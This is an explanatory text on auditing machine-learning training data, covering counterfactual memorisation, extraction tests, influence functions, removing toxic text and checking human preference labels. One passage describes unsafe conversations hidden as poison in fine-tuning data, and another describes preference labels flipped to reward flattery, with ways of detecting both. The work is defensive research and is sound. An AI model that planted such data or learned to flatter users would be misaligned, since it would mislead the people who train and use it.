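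Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, an auditor would need about 16 runs per group to detect a change of 0.2 points, and five per group to detect a change of about 0.35 points.

Overall accuracy can rise even if the remedy harms a small group. If the test set has only 100 images from that group, each image changes the group's accuracy by one percentage point, so comparing accuracy before and after retraining may miss a moderate loss. The auditor should also count the group's training examples that the remedy removed or relabelled, and have a second reviewer look at them before the final training run.

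## Auditing text and language-model training data

A text classifier, like an image classifier, learns from inputs that each have one label, such as a film review labelled "negative". Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, used influence functions to estimate self-influence in three text datasets. The highest-scoring film reviews were atypical. In the highest-scoring tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews. One reviewer wrote of "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". On all three datasets, removing the highest-scoring examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones, as Feldman and Zhang had found for ImageNet.

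Auditing the training data of language models needs a different approach. These models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a 500-token document involves about 500 predictions and has no single label that could be wrong. The auditor may be looking for insults, false statements or private details, and has no list of classes from which to choose a correction. Web text also contains many near-duplicates, such as templates and copied news stories, and retraining a large model hundreds of times is impractical.

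Developers then usually fine-tune the model on instructions with example answers and on preference pairs, in which a person has marked the better of two answers. Preference pairs again have a label, but people often disagree about which answer is better.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the memorisation score to text. They replaced the chance of predicting a label with accuracy, the share of a text's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point:

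counterfactual memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

If models predict 60% of a notice's tokens after training on it and 25% otherwise, its score is 0.35.

Zhang and colleagues used the subsampled estimator on news articles, general web pages and English Wikipedia. For each source, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and left out of about 300.

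The paper compared rankings from separate groups of models to find out how many models were needed. The rank correlation began to level off near 1 at 96 models, although the paper describes the rankings as converging only at 192. Image audits need around 500 models. Text may need fewer because each run gives an accuracy averaged over many tokens, which carries more information than a single right or wrong answer.

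These are some of the scores for news articles:

| Text | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|
| Press release written entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Page mixing English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report about a suspended student | 0.28 |
| Two stock-option reports from the same template | 0.04 |

On the news data, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training documents and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score should be about 0.17. The report about the student scored moderately above average, as did many reports of specific events. The highest scores mostly went to documents in unusual formats and languages, which an auditor may have good reason to keep.

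Some of the worst text gets a low memorisation score. Models couldn't predict badly garbled documents even after training on them, so training made little difference. As with a label that a classifier never fits, the auditor should look at the accuracy with and without the document in training, not only at the difference between the two.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 epochs. The models began to overfit at about the fifth epoch, and memorisation kept growing with more epochs. Developers of large models often train on most of their text only once, so individual documents would probably have much lower scores in those models.

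The same models can be used to measure how much each training document affects predictions on a validation set. In one of the pairs with the strongest influence, the training and validation documents were the same news story, saved under two versions of its web address. Documents with memorisation scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on validation texts than documents with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of them are low-quality text containing nothing useful for predicting other documents.

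### Why verbatim extraction gives different answers

A common test for memorisation, called *extraction*, needs only one model. The tester enters the beginning of a training document and checks whether the model continues it word for word. This measures the risk that the model will reproduce private or copyrighted text for a user.

A model can continue a text correctly without having memorised it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example "The murder was committed by", which a model might complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, explain that extraction assumes a model would never produce the text without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage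 but not for a short or simple one.

Tiwari and colleagues filter out common endings by computing

probability of the ending after its own beginning / average probability of the ending after random beginnings

Suppose a model gives a passage's ending a probability of 0.5 after the passage's own beginning. If the ending's average probability after random beginnings is 0.1, the ratio is only 5, and the ending is probably a stock phrase. An average of 0.00001 would make the ratio 50,000 and show that the ending is specific to that beginning.

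In the largest models of two open families, OPT and Llama, 55–90% of the sequences that would count as memorised under extraction looked like common text by this test. The share depends on the chosen thresholds. To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 passages and found that the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. All 50 passages ended in a name, so the check covers only a narrow kind of text.

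Counterfactual memorisation errs in the opposite direction when a document has near-duplicates. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five whose answers differed by a token or two. They measured self-influence as the fall in loss, and compared each generated answer with the true one using BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1.

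| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| BLEU of the generated answer | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of those without, yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated records far more closely. Zhang and colleagues also found lower scores for duplicated natural text. Among some 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39).

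The ratio in the last row of the table can help spot the problem. It divides a record's influence on its own prediction by the largest influence of any other record, so it is high for a unique record and close to one for a record with a near-duplicate. An auditor who has already trained the models can calculate it without further training. Meeus and colleagues also tried it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and found natural near-duplicates by looking at the lowest ratios among images with above-median self-influence.

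An auditor worried about leaks should run an extraction test, even on documents with low memorisation scores. Counterfactual memorisation is more useful for finding out whether a particular document is responsible for what the model learned.

Some memorisation may be impossible to avoid. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) experimented mainly with artificial languages, whose rules they could specify exactly. They found that a model that learns such a language as well as possible still has to memorise some of its training strings. Feldman's long-tail theory makes a similar prediction for rare images.

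### Estimating memorisation from one training run

Lesci and colleagues estimate counterfactual memorisation without retraining by using *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics. Economists use it to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing how things changed in places that adopted it and in places that did not. Here the "policy" is training on a batch of text:

1. Choose a batch that the model trained on at a known step, and a set of texts that it never trained on.
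2. Measure the model's average loss on both groups just before that step and at a later checkpoint.
3. Subtract the fall in loss on the untrained texts from the fall in loss on the batch.

Here are some invented losses:

| | Before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
| Untrained texts | 3.02 | 2.96 | 0.06 |
| **Estimated memorisation** | | | **0.04** |

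Comparing only the later losses would give 0.06, because the untrained texts were slightly harder from the start. The method removes that initial difference. It assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the loss would have fallen by the same amount in both groups without training on the batch. This is plausible if the developers shuffled the data. The method also assumes that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

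Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They measured the log-likelihood (the loss with its sign reversed) of about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 left out of training, at 96 points in training.

Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. Batches had the largest immediate effect when the learning rate was high, but later training overwrote much of it. By the end of the first epoch, the most recent batches had the largest effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest placing text early in training if a model should learn from it but not memorise it. The pattern was similar across sizes, so researchers could use results from a model with 410 million parameters to predict the pattern in the one with 12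 billion.

The estimate describes one particular model rather than an average over many retrained models, but it gives only the average for a batch of documents. One document's loss may fall faster than the others' for reasons unrelated to training on it, so an auditor can't use the method to choose which documents in a batch to read.

### How far to trust influence estimates

Influence functions do score single documents in a large model, but it is difficult to check whether they pick the right ones. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test:

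1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and found the training sentences that contained it.
2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the answers, and counted how many of the top ten contained the property.

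The models were GPT-2-style and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by the difference between their influence on the first sentence and on the second.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three methods. GradSim compares gradients and ignores the Hessian, TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses a more detailed approximation. They compared these with BM25, a standard text-search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The results below are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, except for the last row, which is for a separate model trained on Wikipedia.

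| Property | Top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia model | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. A word search found "himself" perfectly, so an auditor looking for particular words doesn't need gradients. The facts test put BM25 at a disadvantage because the right and wrong statements differ only in one name, and subtracting their scores leaves little more than a search for that name. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct statement alone.

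Real audits rarely have such neat pairs. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there are", the questions and the facts, but not for reflexives or words such as "anymore".

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still related to the question. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might help. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as a place and a date were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

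Sometimes a model's knowledge of a fact may not depend on any particular sentence. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on them by only 3–4 percentage points, so the models did not need those sentences for most of the facts they knew. The study also used only one seed per model, so some of the differences in which questions the two models got right may be due to chance.

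In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences indirectly related to a grammatical phenomenon matter for learning it. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 phenomena, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences and retrained the models with the same starting parameters and data order.

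Accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also lowered accuracy less. The effect was specific to the phenomenon, since removing the sentences selected for a different one typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Influence estimates can therefore identify a large group of sentences that matters, even when few of them contain the property directly. The test doesn't show whether the estimates rank sentences reliably within that group.

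Removal worked less well in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the instruction data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. One likely reason is that pretraining already gives a model much of the behaviour.

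Luo and colleagues then kept the selected instructions but replaced their answers with ones that either declined to answer or encouraged answering. This changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting the answers to random instructions did. This gives auditors a reason to correct a bad answer instead of deleting the whole example.

Simpler methods also competed strongly in other tests on larger models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to find the training sentences behind a model's factual answers, after changing names in the data to make shared words less helpful. With Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity placed 63% of the relevant sentences in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. Ranking sentences by the similarity of the model's internal representations, which requires no gradients, also placed 63% in the top 50.

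The same benchmark also tests methods for choosing pretraining data for a model with 1 billion parameters. At the later of two training stages, selecting data by gradient similarity or by BM25 gave an average accuracy of 50.3%, compared with 49.8% for random selection. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as the other two.

### Finding text that makes a model toxic

Influence estimates could plausibly be used to find and remove training text that leads a model to produce insults or threats. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) started with a direct approach. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic replies, and retrained without the highest-scoring documents.

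Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Replacing documents flagged by a simple off-the-shelf toxicity classifier worked better. When Coalson and colleagues did this, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 56% to 30%, without making the model worse at predicting text.

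Documents with high influence often contained common words and punctuation that had nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues therefore changed the method, which they call IF-Guide:

1. Subtract each token's influence on harmless replies from its influence on toxic ones.
2. Give priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and select those tokens together with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens.
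3. Keep the selected tokens in the data, but train the model to give them a *lower* probability.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the model on human preferences, and reward-augmented decoding (RAD) steers it away from toxic words as it generates text.

| Treatment | Prompts with at least one toxic reply | Perplexity |
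|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 18.7 |
| Documents with banned words removed | 45% | 18.5 |
| Documents flagged by the classifier removed | 36% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43% | 19.1 |
| RAD | 14% | – |
| IF-Guide | 7% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity most, but it also clearly reduced fluency. Fluency fell much less when Coalson and colleagues applied the method while fine-tuning a finished model. The comparison changes two things at once, because IF-Guide selects text differently and penalises it instead of removing it. The table doesn't include a method that penalises tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from using influence to select text.

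Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on an H100 GPU. Using the much smaller Pythia-160M and some shortcuts reduced this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens selected this way worked about as well for training larger models as those selected with Llama-3.2-1B.

Jiao and colleagues tested attribution methods on fine-tuning data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, similar to the poisoned-instruction test of f-INE, and gave the methods other unsafe conversations as queries. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe refusals of harmful requests.

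The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list. A random order would score below 0.01. WildGuard and Llama Guard are models trained to recognise unsafe text. The last three methods use Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
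| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The refusals share their subject and style with the unsafe conversations, so the attribution methods often flagged them too. Deleting the flagged refusals would remove examples that teach a model to refuse. The two best classifiers were hardly affected, but the moderation tool's result shows that an auditor can't rely on just any classifier. Influence estimates make more sense for an unwanted behaviour that no existing classifier recognises.

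### Checking human preference labels

Developers use preference pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score r. The usual loss is

−ln σ(r of the preferred answer − r of the other answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If somebody reversed the label, the loss on the same scores would be 2.13. A high loss can therefore expose an isolated mistake, as it does for a mislabelled photograph.

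A bias that many labellers share, such as a preference for long answers, is harder to find because the reward model learns it too. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for biased labels using a small set of trusted pairs chosen to expose the bias, such as pairs in which the better answer is short. It flags training pairs that raise the reward model's loss on the trusted set.

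Researchers trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. In one test, they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In another, they reversed 4.2% to favour answers that flattered or agreed with the user. Influence functions detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 in the first test and 0.71 in the second. Other scores, including the reward model's confidence in each label, reached only about 0.6.

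Min and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions found more of the reversed labels than either model. The lead over GPT-4o was small for length (5.3%) and larger for flattery (14.8%). Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so an auditor should repeat this comparison before choosing influence functions, the more complicated method.

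As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the trusted pairs came from a different dataset. The auditor also has to suspect a particular bias to choose pairs that reveal it.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues applied the length test to the original labels and asked people to review the 100 most suspicious pairs, along with 100 random ones:

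| Pairs reviewed | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A reviewer who starts with the suspicious pairs finds wrong labels more than three times as fast. Automatically reversing all 100 labels would help little, because it would correct 47 labels but make 38 correct ones wrong.

Min and colleagues compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes to save storage. This took about 11 hours for 100,000 pairs, and calculating the influence scores then took 92 seconds. An auditor who keeps the compressed gradients can therefore test for several suspected biases, each with its own trusted set, with little extra computing time.
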